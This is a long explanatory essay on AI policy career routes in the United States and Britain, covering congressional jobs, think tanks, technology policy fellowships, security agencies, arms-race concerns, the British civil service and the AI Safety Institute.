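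The guide warned that congressional staff often work 50 to 60 hours a week while Congress is in session, for low pay and with little job security. One former aide it quoted had found the other staff too unpleasant to stay, although the job had led to a better one. According to 80,000 Hours, people often leave after a few years. This turnover opens up jobs for those who stay and gives them former colleagues all over Washington. In a 2013 study that 80,000 Hours cites, 80% of congressional staff were satisfied with their jobs, though the least satisfied staff had presumably already left.

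A recent graduate could start as an intern or staff assistant and expect to become a legislative assistant in two to three years in the House, or three to five in the Senate. Someone with an advanced degree or several years' expertise could apply directly for a mid-level job, although many offices prefer to promote people they know. The guide told beginners to take almost any job they could get, even one unrelated to AI. An aide hired to work on tax could help the colleague who handled AI and would be the natural successor when that colleague left.

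Contacts were essential, since many offices never advertise their jobs. *How I got an entry-level role in Congress*, which won the Forum's prize for April 2021, describes one search. The anonymous author spent about 20 hours a week on it for three months, mostly emailing strangers and former colleagues to ask for a short call. Openings could attract hundreds of applications, so the author tried to apply within 24 hours and to find someone who would mention their name to the office. The author eventually got a job that a contact had mentioned when asked about a different vacancy. The first interview was the day after the author sent a résumé, and the offer came within about a week.

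The new aide's search took roughly 260 hours, slightly less than that of the German medical graduate who applied for 20 jobs in the movement and got none. Two cases can't establish that Congress was easier to enter, but the aide got in despite being a B student with a degree they considered unimpressive. Grades mattered less than having already interned for a committee. The aide's parents supported them financially through that unpaid internship and the months of searching, and people without such support had a much harder time. All congressional offices have since received money to pay interns, though each decides how much to offer.

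### What think tanks offered

A think tank studies policy questions and tries to get officials to use the answers. Its staff write reports and articles, brief officials and organise workshops. In Washington, think tanks also employ many people between government jobs. A new president has about 4,000 political posts to fill and finds many of the candidates at sympathetic think tanks. Matheny, for example, moved from CSET to the Biden White House in 2021. Some outgoing appointees take jobs at think tanks.

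The same elections create openings in Congress. When the Democrats won the White House and the Senate, the new administration hired many staff away from Congress just as Senate Democrats gained more committee jobs to fill. The Forum guide appeared a few months later, which was an unusually good time for Democrats to apply.

80,000 Hours suggested think tanks as an alternative to Congress for people who would rather spend most of their time on research, and said that government experience helps people get think tank jobs. According to Open Philanthropy's 2021 advertisement for its fellowship, think tanks wanted junior staff with a recent degree, some research experience and a willingness to help with events as well as reports. More senior applicants needed several years of research and writing, and preferably a doctorate. Knowledge of Chinese, Russian or data analysis helped at both levels.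 Think tanks also tended to care about conventional credentials. *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* placed most of them between a start-up and a hospital IT department in how strictly they required a college degree.

Tudor and Warner gave some reason to doubt that think-tank research changes much. The United States had over 1,800 think tanks in 2019, more than twice as many as in 1980, but their collective influence had not kept pace. Members of Congress and their staff complained that even good outside analysis often failed to address what they needed. Political leanings and corporate sponsors made some of it hard to trust. Tudor and Warner concluded that Congress had plenty of information but too little capacity to absorb it. If they were right, writing another report on AI would achieve less than adding a person to a congressional office who could understand the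 existing ones.

### How the fellowships worked

Fellowships place such people in offices at no cost to the office. An outside organisation selects, trains and pays the fellows and introduces them to possible hosts. The host decides whether to accept a fellow, then directs their work as it would any other employee's. In Congress, fellows do roughly what a legislative assistant does, including research, drafting bills and preparing for hearings.

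The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long run one of the best-known programmes, which places people with a science doctorate, or an engineering master's and work experience, for a year at a time. The stipend was $75,000 to $100,000 when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* announced 15 fellows for 2026, its sixteenth cohort, in personal offices and committees of both chambers.

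Congressional offices wanted far more fellows than they could get. According to Open Philanthropy, TechCongress received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and 100 offices were interested in AAAS's 30 fellows in 2019. An extra fellow would probably have filled an empty place instead of displacing somebody, which makes the case for a fellowship stronger than for an ordinary job. But the offices were asking for free labour. Transformer quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wonders why Congress borrows experts when it could hire its own. Congress sets its own budget, but voters often think it already has too many staff, so few politicians argue for more.

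### Open Philanthropy's fellowship

Open Philanthropy took applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship until 15 September 2021. Fellows could work at an executive agency, a congressional office or a think tank, but recent graduates were eligible only for think tanks. Most fellows trained for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, while keeping their job or course. They then had two months to find a host, with introductions and interview coaching, and had to leave the programme if they didn't find one. Congressional fellows instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks and had another three to find an office. Placements lasted 6 months for junior fellows and 12 for the others, and could be renewed for the same period.

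The fellowship was meant to be much like an AAAS or TechCongress fellowship, but it selected fellows differently. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* lists three main criteria: sufficient alignment with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities, fit for policy work, and some relevant expertise. The selectors planned to give more weight to personality and communication than to knowledge of government, because they could teach that knowledge. The expertise requirement was also fairly loose, so someone who had worked in health technology might qualify without having built an AI system.

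According to Open Philanthropy's list of hosts, ten of the fifteen people placed in the first cohort went to think tanks and other non-profits, such as the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three went to the executive branch and two to Congress. Both congressional placements were in the Senate, one with a subcommittee on space and science and the other with Martin Heinrich, a co-chair of the Senate's AI caucus. Although the programme was intended mainly to start government careers, most of the cohort went outside government. Citizenship may partly explain this, since the organisers expected non-citizens to find think tanks the easiest to enter.

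The cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some hosts and the cost of running the programme. Little of the benefit was likely to be immediate. The Forum guide said congressional fellows rarely bring about much change during their placement, because they spend most of their first year learning how Congress works.

### Horizon

Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it could repeat the programme, mainly because it lacked people to run it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service took over the work in 2022. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its founders included Remco Zwetsloot, the political scientist who had worked with both GovAI and CSET, and its initial funder was Open Philanthropy.

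Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows full-time in think tanks, Congress, federal agencies and the White House since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*. It was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort and more than twice the size of Open Philanthropy's first.

The terms have become more generous. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that fellows in the 2027 cohort can stay with a host for up to two years. Opportunity Desk (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Even allowing for inflation, a junior fellow earns considerably more than legislative correspondents did in 2013. Nearly all fellows find a host and most get several offers,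 as one would expect when candidates are well qualified and cost the host nothing.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* calls the work highly scalable, meaning more money could achieve more without necessarily displacing other funders. Horizon's growth fits this view, but the number of placements does not measure how much the fellows achieved in them.

Horizon has also supported the older programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, as well as $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but some critics object to the links between technology fellowships and the industry.

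By 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, offered an alternative AI policy fellowship for mid-career people. Some fellows already work in Congress or the administration, so the program does not need to find them jobs. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent was scarce, especially on the right. He often hears from congressional staff whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI.

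### Running for office

In 2022, Carrick Flynn, who had warned in 2017 against promoting policies too early, ran for Congress himself. He entered the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, with pandemic prevention as his main issue. A political action committee funded largely by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, spent more than $10 million to support him. Flynn finished second with about 18% of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the primary with about 37% and later won the seat.

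Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes, so the committee spent over $750 on each. The same $10 million would have paid for about 52 fellows at the 2022 average. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the money, which had become an issue in the campaign. His opponents could present him as a distant billionaire's candidate. Advertising made his name known, but it could not make up for Salinas's local allies and years of work in Oregon politics.

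A single defeat is weak evidence about another candidate's odds. 80,000 Hours counted 102 former congressional staff among the 535 members of one recent Congress. But it estimated that a randomly chosen former staffer had a 1 in 330 chance of ever winning a seat, which is too low to be the main reason for taking a staff job. The odds would be better for those who wanted to run.

### Choosing between them

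For an American graduate without an advanced degree, a job in a House office was probably the quickest way to real responsibility. A specialist with a doctorate could save several years by winning a fellowship, which led straight to mid-level work.

The main drawback of working in Congress was partisanship. Staff who had worked for one party could rarely switch to the other, and they lost their jobs if their member lost an election. Think-tank researchers could more easily advise both parties, at least if their institution had no strong political leaning, and could keep working on AI when control of Congress changed. Aides in the minority had less power, but could still prepare bills for later or work on less partisan issues, which in 2021 still included AI.

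Influence is harder to compare. A committee aide can insert a clause into a bill, while a researcher has to persuade somebody else to do it. But the aide needs a member who agrees, or at least doesn't mind. The researcher can spend a year on a question that no politician has asked yet, as CSET did with computer chips, which suited a field that still had few proposals.

Experience in Congress was most valuable inside Washington, where federal agencies, advocacy groups and lobbying firms wanted people who knew how bills pass. Employers elsewhere might not recognise an aide's work, because aides, unlike researchers, seldom had their names on what they wrote. Permanent residents could take most jobs in Congress, although some offices favoured citizens, and only about 600 of more than 3,000 Senate staff held a security clearance. Many executive branch jobs, by contrast, required both citizenship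 and a clearance.

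## Why were national security and the executive branch recommended?

The executive branch carries out the laws Congress writes on AI, equips the armed forces and negotiates with other countries. 80,000 Hours expected senior posts there to be among the most influential in US AI policy, and many of the offices it listed dealt with defence, intelligence or diplomacy. An AI specialist could also do harm in these offices, because officials whose job is to stay ahead of rivals might treat AI as a race.

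### Why security agencies seemed likely to matter

The United States had remained a superpower for half a century largely by having better technology than its adversaries, and 80,000 Hours thought it was looking to AI to keep that lead. The military already used AI in cybersecurity, logistics and image processing. In February 2019 the Pentagon launched an AI strategy that relied on a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced $2 billion for AI programmes over five years, according to ASME's *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center*.

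The Defense Department's size was another reason. It employs almost three million people and has by far the largest discretionary budget in the government. The government can also make companies put its contracts ahead of other customers' orders, so it could affect AI developers without passing a new law.

Officials also said they needed help. At every conference on national security and technology that 80,000 Hours attended, speakers complained about the government's lack of AI expertise. Much of this demand was probably for engineers, though agencies also seemed to want policy staff who understood the technology. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that few jobs focused specifically on AI and security, but that very few people knew both subjects well. She expected the number of jobs to grow.

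The clearest sign of official interest was the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018 and which ran until 2021. Its leaders were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Jason Matheny of CSET was also a member. The commission invited outsiders to send ideas, and Horowitz and Kahn (2020) responded with *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, an article on how little officials knew about AI.

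NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covered the AI workforce, computer hardware, cooperation with allies and ethical use, among other subjects. It included a funding table and draft legislative language, so Congress could adopt the proposals quickly. This was encouraging for people hoping to work on AI in government. But the commissioners also wrote that they wanted to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition", an attitude that many people in AI governance feared.

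### From graduate school to a political appointment

The usual route began with a graduate degree. 80,000 Hours recommended studying law or machine learning at a top school, or getting a master's in security studies, public policy or international relations. People in Washington often have to judge strangers quickly, so they rely heavily on credentials. Toner thought anyone serious about the field would need some kind of graduate degree, and was about to start one in security studies.

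The next step was an entry programme. The best known was the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) programme, which gave people with recent advanced degrees two years in a federal agency and a way into a permanent job. In its last years, about 330 people completed it each year. Brundage also suggested the White House Fellows and the Presidential Innovation Fellows.

Scientists could also work as contractors giving technical support to DARPA or to IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. This was a common route to becoming a programme manager, who often directs more than $10 million of research a year.

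Most career officials are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. A new graduate typically started at grade 5 or 7, someone with a master's degree at grade 9 and someone with a doctorate at grade 11. Officials generally had to spend a year at one grade before moving up, and in professional jobs promotions at the lower levels skip a grade. The quickest climb to grade 15 therefore took seven years from grade 5 and five years from grade 9. In theory, someone who spent two years on a master's degree would reach grade 15 no sooner than someone who had started work at grade 5 instead.

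But few people climb at the maximum speed, and 80,000 Hours thought that those who started at the bottom of an agency found it very hard to advance, though it published no promotion figures by starting grade. It therefore generally advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch and preferred congressional offices, where beginners would learn more and make better contacts. Toner, by contrast, thought almost any government post could teach someone how these organisations work, provided they first checked that it would not limit what they could do next.

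80,000 Hours also advised against joining the military to get into AI policy, because officers have many ranks to climb and spend their first years on unrelated work. People who had already served were in a better position, particularly if they had attended an elite academy such as West Point or reached the rank of captain (lieutenant in the Navy).

The Senior Executive Service (SES) is above grade 15. Its members pass the wishes of political appointees on to the rest of the civil service. Most have worked their way up in government, although appointees may hold up to 10% of the posts. Average SES pay was about $207,000 in 2024, compared with about $115,000 for a mid-range grade 12 official in Washington in 2025.

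Political appointees, chosen by the president, vice president and agency heads, hold the top positions. 80,000 Hours thought they would probably have the most influence over AI policy. They often come from companies, universities, think tanks or the military, so outsiders can get these jobs without working their way up through the civil service, though competition is extremely strong. Officials whom 80,000 Hours interviewed suggested finding someone who was rising quickly, winning their trust and becoming indispensable to them. The officials thought this could bring influence faster than almost any other strategy, if the person turned out to be a good choice.

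### Citizenship, clearances and party

Many security jobs require a clearance, which gives access to classified information after a background check. Recent drug use, dual citizenship or many close foreign friends can make one harder to get. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep ten years of records of their foreign travel and home addresses, including a contact who could confirm each address.

Foreigners had far fewer options. In 2019, 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* warned that some of the best long-term posts would not be open to them. The 2023 revision said only that these posts might be much harder to get. Toner, an Australian, said that people from a few allied countries could get some clearances, but that she would need US citizenship for the ones relevant to her.

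She expected her time in China to be a bigger obstacle to a security clearance than her nationality. 80,000 Hours also recommended becoming a China specialist, which could conflict with its advice to work in national security, because years in Beijing could make someone more useful to a security agency but also make the agency reluctant to trust them.

Party ties limit political appointees much as they limit congressional staff, though civil servants can stay neutral until someone offers them a political post. 80,000 Hours was warning by 2026 that even past donations could tie a person to one party for many jobs. For example, anyone who gave to Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign may have left a public record of supporting a Democrat.

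### What each body could decide

The recommended bodies have very different powers. The decisions in the last column are illustrations.

| Body | Main role | A decision about AI it could shape |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Coordinates security policy for the president | Whether to seek an agreement with China on military AI |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on science | How much priority federal research plans give to AI safety |
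| Defense Department | Runs and equips the armed forces | Which tests an autonomous weapon must pass |
| DARPA | Funds research for the military | Whether to pay for work on more reliable AI |
| IARPA | Funds research for intelligence agencies | Whether to pay for ways to detect tampering with AI |
| State Department | Conducts diplomacy and arms control | Which limits and inspections to propose to other countries |

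Posts in the two White House offices are among the hardest to get, and usually go to people with long experience or established contacts. Their staff can bring a subject to the president's attention, but depend on departments to carry out any decision. A programme manager at DARPA or IARPA has less influence over national policy but much more control over a particular budget. Taking that job is probably the easiest way for a scientist worried about AI safety to get something done, although research that makes AI more reliable may also make armed forces more willing to use it.

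Brundage expected the National Security Council and the Pentagon's policy office to be important in shaping rules for autonomous weapons. Toner thought outsiders paid too much attention to weapons. She described the Defense Department as "basically one huge back office" and expected it to use machine learning for logistics, personnel and finance before relying on it in battle. Someone who joined to prevent dangerous weapons might therefore spend years on data storage and purchasing rules. Those rules could still matter if the same staff went on to buy more dangerous systems.

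Civilian agencies also had important powers. The Office of Management and Budget helps decide how agencies buy and use AI, and the Energy Department oversees laboratories with some of the country's largest supercomputers. In 2019 CSET urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a national AI test bed and technical standards for AI safety. Toner expected other countries to copy such standards if anyone could write them.

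### Could security experts feed an arms race?

The main objection to this path is that treating AI as a security matter could help start an arms race. Brundage's 2017 guide warned against stressing the advantage over rivals, but it also suggested DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as possible places for long-term policy research. Stressing what rivals were doing would be a good way to get attention and money at those offices.

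In *Technology Roulette* (2018), the CNAS report that Open Philanthropy drew on when it funded CSET, Danzig made a related argument to security officials. He accepted that the armed forces had strong reasons to seek superior technology, but thought that pursuing it would make accidents more likely. The threat of retaliation can discourage attacks but can't prevent mistakes. New technology also soon spreads to countries that will probably spend less on safety, and more can go wrong as more complex systems interact. He thought that keeping humans "in the loop" to supervise the machines offered little protection and would offer even less in future.

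He concluded that American security agencies would sometimes lose control of what they created, and that nobody could reliably estimate the risk. He wanted the agencies to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and to design systems from the start so that they could recover from failures. His most demanding recommendation was that the United States help its opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties.

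Paul Scharre, who ran the technology programme at CNAS, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about perceptions. In an article that CNAS (2019) summarised, he argued that the real danger was belief in a race, not falling behind, because that belief could lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he added that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. If he was right, officials were talking about a race that did not yet exist, and careless advisers could help start one.

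Defenders of the career path reply that armed forces will adopt AI whether or not effective altruists work for them, and that cautious insiders could restrain them. 80,000 Hours thought governments could either cause a race to the bottom on safety or prevent one. The officials it interviewed said they had more often done good by blocking harmful policies, and Toner's example of Robert Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis fits this. Most of Danzig's remedies need people inside the agencies to carry them out. Two insiders, an IARPA programme manager and the head of a DARPA office, were interested enough to join the panel when CNAS launched his report.

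The reply is convincing as a defence of taking a job. Hiring an additional junior official hardly increases the Pentagon's interest in AI, and Brundage's warning was about what people say rather than where they work. The reply is less convincing about what officials do as they become more senior, because their superiors may expect them to help the country win.

The National Security Commission on AI presented AI mainly as a competition, even though Matheny was a member and responsible use was one of its themes. In 2020 it proposed cooperation with allies and partners, whereas Danzig had stressed working with opponents. But in its final report it urged the government to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The agreement was a real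 but narrow restraint, and it's unclear how much the commission contributed to it.

Restraint by one country may also achieve little. 80,000 Hours credits Ben Buchanan, a specialist in cyber conflict, with the point that a country that decides not to race must also convince its rivals that it isn't racing. An official who quietly delays a weapon does not reassure the Chinese government, so this point favours jobs in diplomacy, arms control and safety standards over jobs developing military AI. 80,000 Hours seems to have moved in the same direction, since its 2026 review mentions significant potential for harm at the Defense Department and says it has not recommended many roles there.

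### What survived to 2026

Most of the recommended institutions still existed in 2026, and 80,000 Hours continued to list the two White House offices, the State Department and the intelligence agencies as relevant to AI. The Pentagon had absorbed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a larger office for data and AI several years earlier.

President Trump ordered the termination of the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) programme on 19 February 2025. That August, *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025), issued by the government's personnel office, OPM, repealed the programme's rules. OPM had already cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists, and fewer than 650 fellows remained. It argued that agencies could recruit the same people through other programmes, and estimated that closing the programme would save at least $3.7 million a year,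 or roughly $11,000 for each person who would have completed the fellowship. Partnership for Public Service's *Statement on the termination of the Presidential Management Fellows Program* called the decision a huge loss of young talent. 80,000 Hours still listed the fellowship in its 2026 review.

Federal internships and the Recent Graduates programme continued, and the government was recruiting more technical staff. Its new Tech Force had taken on about 500 engineers by November (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), and the Pentagon ran its own branch (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). The older US Digital Corps also survived, and its largest class yet graduated in July (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

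For engineers, these programmes are a good replacement, but for most policy graduates they are not. Tech Force jobs also last only two years, although a House bill would make it easier to stay (Newhouse, 2026: *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

Career officials may also have less job security now. A rule from OPM (2026), in effect since 9 March, lets agencies quickly remove people in certain important posts for misconduct, poor performance or "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". EPI, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the change, reported that it could cover about 50,000 employees, or 2% of the federal workforce, once the president issued a separate order naming the posts. The argument for cautious insiders depends on officials being able to object to a reckless plan and keep their jobs. Under this rule, a manager could treat an official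 who delayed a presidential AI project over safety as trying to sabotage it.

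## What routes were recommended in the United Kingdom?

British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, and so do nearly all of their superiors. A new prime minister's team brings in only about a hundred political appointees, called special advisers, who work alongside the civil service. An American president brings in 4,000 political appointees. Ministers come from Parliament. An AI expert in a London think tank therefore can't expect a friendly government to put them in charge of an agency, as might happen in Washington. They can join the civil service and work their way up, or they can join a party and try to become a minister or get close to one.

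Civil servants also change posts often and can move between different subjects, especially early in their careers. This suited people preparing for a time when governments would take AI seriously, because an official working on farming or pensions could apply to join an AI team once one existed. But frequent moves also take officials away from a subject just as they have learned it.

### The civil service

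Brundage included one sentence of career advice for Britain in his 2017 guide. He thought it might help to assist a Member of Parliament (MP), work in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, or join the Fast Stream, a graduate scheme meant to move people quickly into senior jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs* gave much more detail, drawing on conversations with eight serving civil servants and several other insiders. Most of the advice dates from the years when Britain was preparing to leave the European Union. 80,000 Hours thought a civil service career could do more good than earning to give, for people likely to reach an influential post, work on a pressing problem and do the job better than whoever would otherwise have it.

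Its best example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. After Labour's victory in 1997, Tony Blair told a new health minister, Alan Milburn, that the party had no health policy and that he had to find one. Milburn met Graham Winyard, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, and according to Winyard, NICE began at that meeting. This is close to the policy window that 80,000 Hours hoped for in AI, although Winyard was already near the top of his department and had something to propose.

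80,000 Hours estimated that someone who joined the civil service through a graduate scheme would take about four years to reach grade 7, a middle-management level, and about 15 to reach the senior civil service. There were roughly 5,100 senior civil servants, or 3.5% of the 145,000 officials at or above the level where graduate schemes start. Most schemes had a starting salary of £28,000, and median pay in the senior civil service was £81,500.

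As in the American article, 80,000 Hours divided the government's whole budget by the number of senior civil servants, which gave £157 million each. This figure has the same faults as the American one. One interviewee's story is better evidence of what a less senior official can do. She decided how £250 million was spent while reviewing a department's spending for the Treasury, because ministers were examining only larger sums. But many other civil servants told 80,000 Hours that they did not feel they had much influence.

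80,000 Hours preferred the Treasury's own graduate scheme, the generalist Fast Stream and the diplomatic Fast Stream. It generally advised against joining as an economist or statistician, since generalists tend to decide the main parts of a policy and ask specialists only for particular analyses. It made an exception for people with a postgraduate degree in science or engineering, who could try the science and engineering scheme. It advised anyone with four or more years' experience to apply directly for a more senior job. A commenter on an FAQ by Kirsten, a forum contributor, doubted that the Fast Stream was much better than direct entry even for beginners. Boris Johnson's government later decided to pause recruitment to the Fast Stream, but the decision did not stand, according to the Institute for Government's *How to reform the civil service fast stream*.

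The quickest way to rise in the civil service was to work in a minister's private office, which runs the minister's day and handles correspondence with the department. For work on AI risk, 80,000 Hours suggested the Government Office for Science, which had about 80 staff, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which one interviewee expected to make much of Britain's future AI policy. In 2023 the government moved AI policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and broke up the business department that Brundage had recommended.

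Many government posts were open to citizens of Commonwealth and European countries, which made London more accessible to foreigners than Washington. But officials had to carry out policies they disagreed with. 80,000 Hours also warned readers never to mislead a minister for the sake of a better outcome, because the system depends on ministers being able to trust their officials.

### Working for an MP

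80,000 Hours advised graduates to choose jobs in government departments over jobs in Parliament, which it thought had less influence on policy. Some effective altruists who knew Westminster disagreed, since politicians make the final decisions and hardly anyone in the movement worked for them. One insider estimated around 2019 that about 40 effective altruists were civil servants and none were in politics. The same person thought the two routes were about equally valuable at entry level, and that the choice of MP mattered more than the choice of route.

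An MP has a publicly funded budget for three to six staff, split between Westminster and the constituency. In 2020 a parliamentary assistant typically earned about £25,000 for writing speeches and briefings, following legislation and dealing with journalists. Each vacancy attracted around 200 applicants, although Conservative MPs tended to get fewer than Labour ones. Most assistants were under 35 and soon moved on to lobbying, charities or think tanks.

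An assistant's influence depends heavily on how much the MP needs them, and it can shrink if the MP is promoted. One researcher's MP became a minister at the end of the researcher's first week. Civil servants and a special adviser then handled policy, and the researcher had little to do for the rest of the year.

### Advice for other Europeans

*AI policy careers in the EU* (Langosco, 2019) adapted parts of Bowerman's American article for citizens of other European countries, using interviews with people in EU institutions and national governments. The EU had real power over trade and commercial standards, while member states kept control of defence and most foreign policy. Two or three fairly junior officials at the European Commission might draft a law, but a newcomer could spend years on an unrelated subject, such as fisheries, before reaching a relevant team. Langosco leaned towards starting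 in a national government, partly because moving from there to the EU institutions was easier than moving the other way.

The advice was still limited at the end of the period. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Career Resources* (November 2022) listed what existed for Europeans, with a warning that the team had no expertise in European policy careers.

### Two new government bodies

In 2018 the government committed £1 billion to an agreement with the AI industry and created several small bodies. The Office for AI, shared by the business and digital departments, was to help companies adopt AI and train workers to use it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was to advise on responsible use. It started work that November and had no power to regulate, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018).

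People who knew both the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the Office for AI thought the CDEI was the better place to work on the risks of AI, because it was closer to any future regulation. Someone with no background in AI might learn more at the Office for AI. The Treasury, the Cabinet Office or the prime minister's office could be better for a career than either.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, with a budget of £4.5 million, according to its *Two year review* (2021). Its main reports covered online targeting and biased algorithms, which Brundage would have called short-term issues. The CDEI recommended that a regulator oversee how social media platforms target content, and reported that the government had adopted the spirit of this recommendation in its draft online safety law.

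The Office for AI's clearest result was the National AI Strategy of September 2021, which the CDEI helped to develop. In it, the government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. The statement required little action, but it was remarkable for a government to publish it more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

Neither the Office for AI nor the CDEI lasted. In February 2024 the government dropped the Office for AI's name and renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, UKAuthority reported. In January 2025 it split up that unit, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The staff moved with their work to other teams in the same department, so a civil service career could continue after the unit was gone.

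### Cambridge and Parliament

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded at Cambridge University in 2012, was one of the few employers Brundage listed for long-term research. Its academics also gave evidence to Parliament. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI endorsed CSER's testimony on cyber security, technology with both civilian and military uses, and a possible arms race, but did not recognise risks from superintelligence.

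Cambridge students, with CSER's support, created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017. All-party groups bring together MPs and members of the Lords who share an interest, but have no formal powers. According to CSER, the group started with 18 members, including the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. Students and volunteers ran it until March 2019, when Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, took over with Caroline Baylon.

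According to *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), the group's costs were £63,500 for the 13 months to June 2021, which paid for about 1.7 full-time staff. This sum was less than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on each of its first technology policy fellows. By June 2021, 108 parliamentarians had joined the group.

Its main success was a new House of Lords committee on how the government prepares for extreme risks, confirmed in April 2020. The following March the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment. Almost five years later, weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, found noticeable improvements, such as the government assessing some risks over five years instead of two. The public risk register still left out AI risk, though the government discussed AI in other security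 documents and was paying for safety research.

weeatquince lowered the rating for this success from high to medium. The group got credit for 50% of the outside work that led to the changes, and the chance that they would not have happened without it was put at 67%. The two numbers measure different things, because several organisations can each be necessary for the same result. They are one participant's judgement, but few policy groups publish anything as specific, and fewer still go back to mark themselves down. A later success, the Scottish government's plan of May 2021 for a Future Generations Commissioner, fell from medium to low because less had changed than expected.

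The group was also fragile. When Baylon took over most of the work, its focus shifted to her specialities, defence and Ukraine. A family emergency in early 2024 then left it with no staff, and it shut down until November 2025.

Other organisations had continued the work on risk, notably the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank founded in around 2019. Its first leaders were Angus Mercer, a former head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther. She had worked in seven government departments and, according to CSER, co-founded HIPE, a network that helps civil servants have more impact. CLTR later recruited Jess Whittlestone from Cambridge to work on AI. She had already advised the CDEI and the Office for AI, according to a notice copied on the Longterm Wiki.

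### Did Britain matter enough?

The strongest argument for working in British AI policy was that DeepMind was based in London. Stefan Torges of the Effective Altruism Foundation examined this in an EA Forum post before Britain left the EU. He thought direct influence over existing developers was probably more important than indirect influence, such as setting an example for other countries. But DeepMind had belonged to Google's parent company since 2014, and Torges did not know what legal power Britain had over it, even in a war or other emergency. He called for research on the question.

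Torges thought the best reason to work on European governance was personal fit. Many American government jobs were closed to foreigners, so a British graduate might achieve more at home even if Washington mattered more. He considered the other general reasons "fairly weak". Another European effective altruist compared the options in 2020 and also preferred American national security policy to British technology policy, but thought this might change if hundreds of people went into the American field and very few into the British one.

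One advantage of working in Britain was easier access to policymakers. A group with fewer than two full-time staff had helped to create a House of Lords committee, and it's hard to imagine one that small doing the same in the US Senate. But persuading a British minister is less useful than persuading a senior American official if the companies concerned are in California.

### The summit and the institute

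This access began to look much more valuable in 2023. That spring, Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced AI models and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Before the autumn, Ben Stevenson told forum readers that the civil service had sent out offers for new AI jobs and that British politics seemed increasingly important to AI safety.

On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the EU and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

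The institute's best-known recruits came from AI companies rather than the Fast Stream. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, a former GovAI manager, went to OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup* says that people who took BlueDot's AI safety courses also work at the institute, but it is promotional and gives no number.

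By 80,000 Hours' figures, a graduate who joined the civil service in 2017 would have reached grade 7 in about 2021 and the senior civil service only in about 2032. When the government suddenly wanted experts, it hired them from outside, and people with technical or research careers could skip most of the grades. Officials already in post were still needed to organise a summit and get other departments to agree to it. DeepMind's presence in London also proved useful in a way Torges had not stressed, because it meant the government could hire AI researchers nearby.

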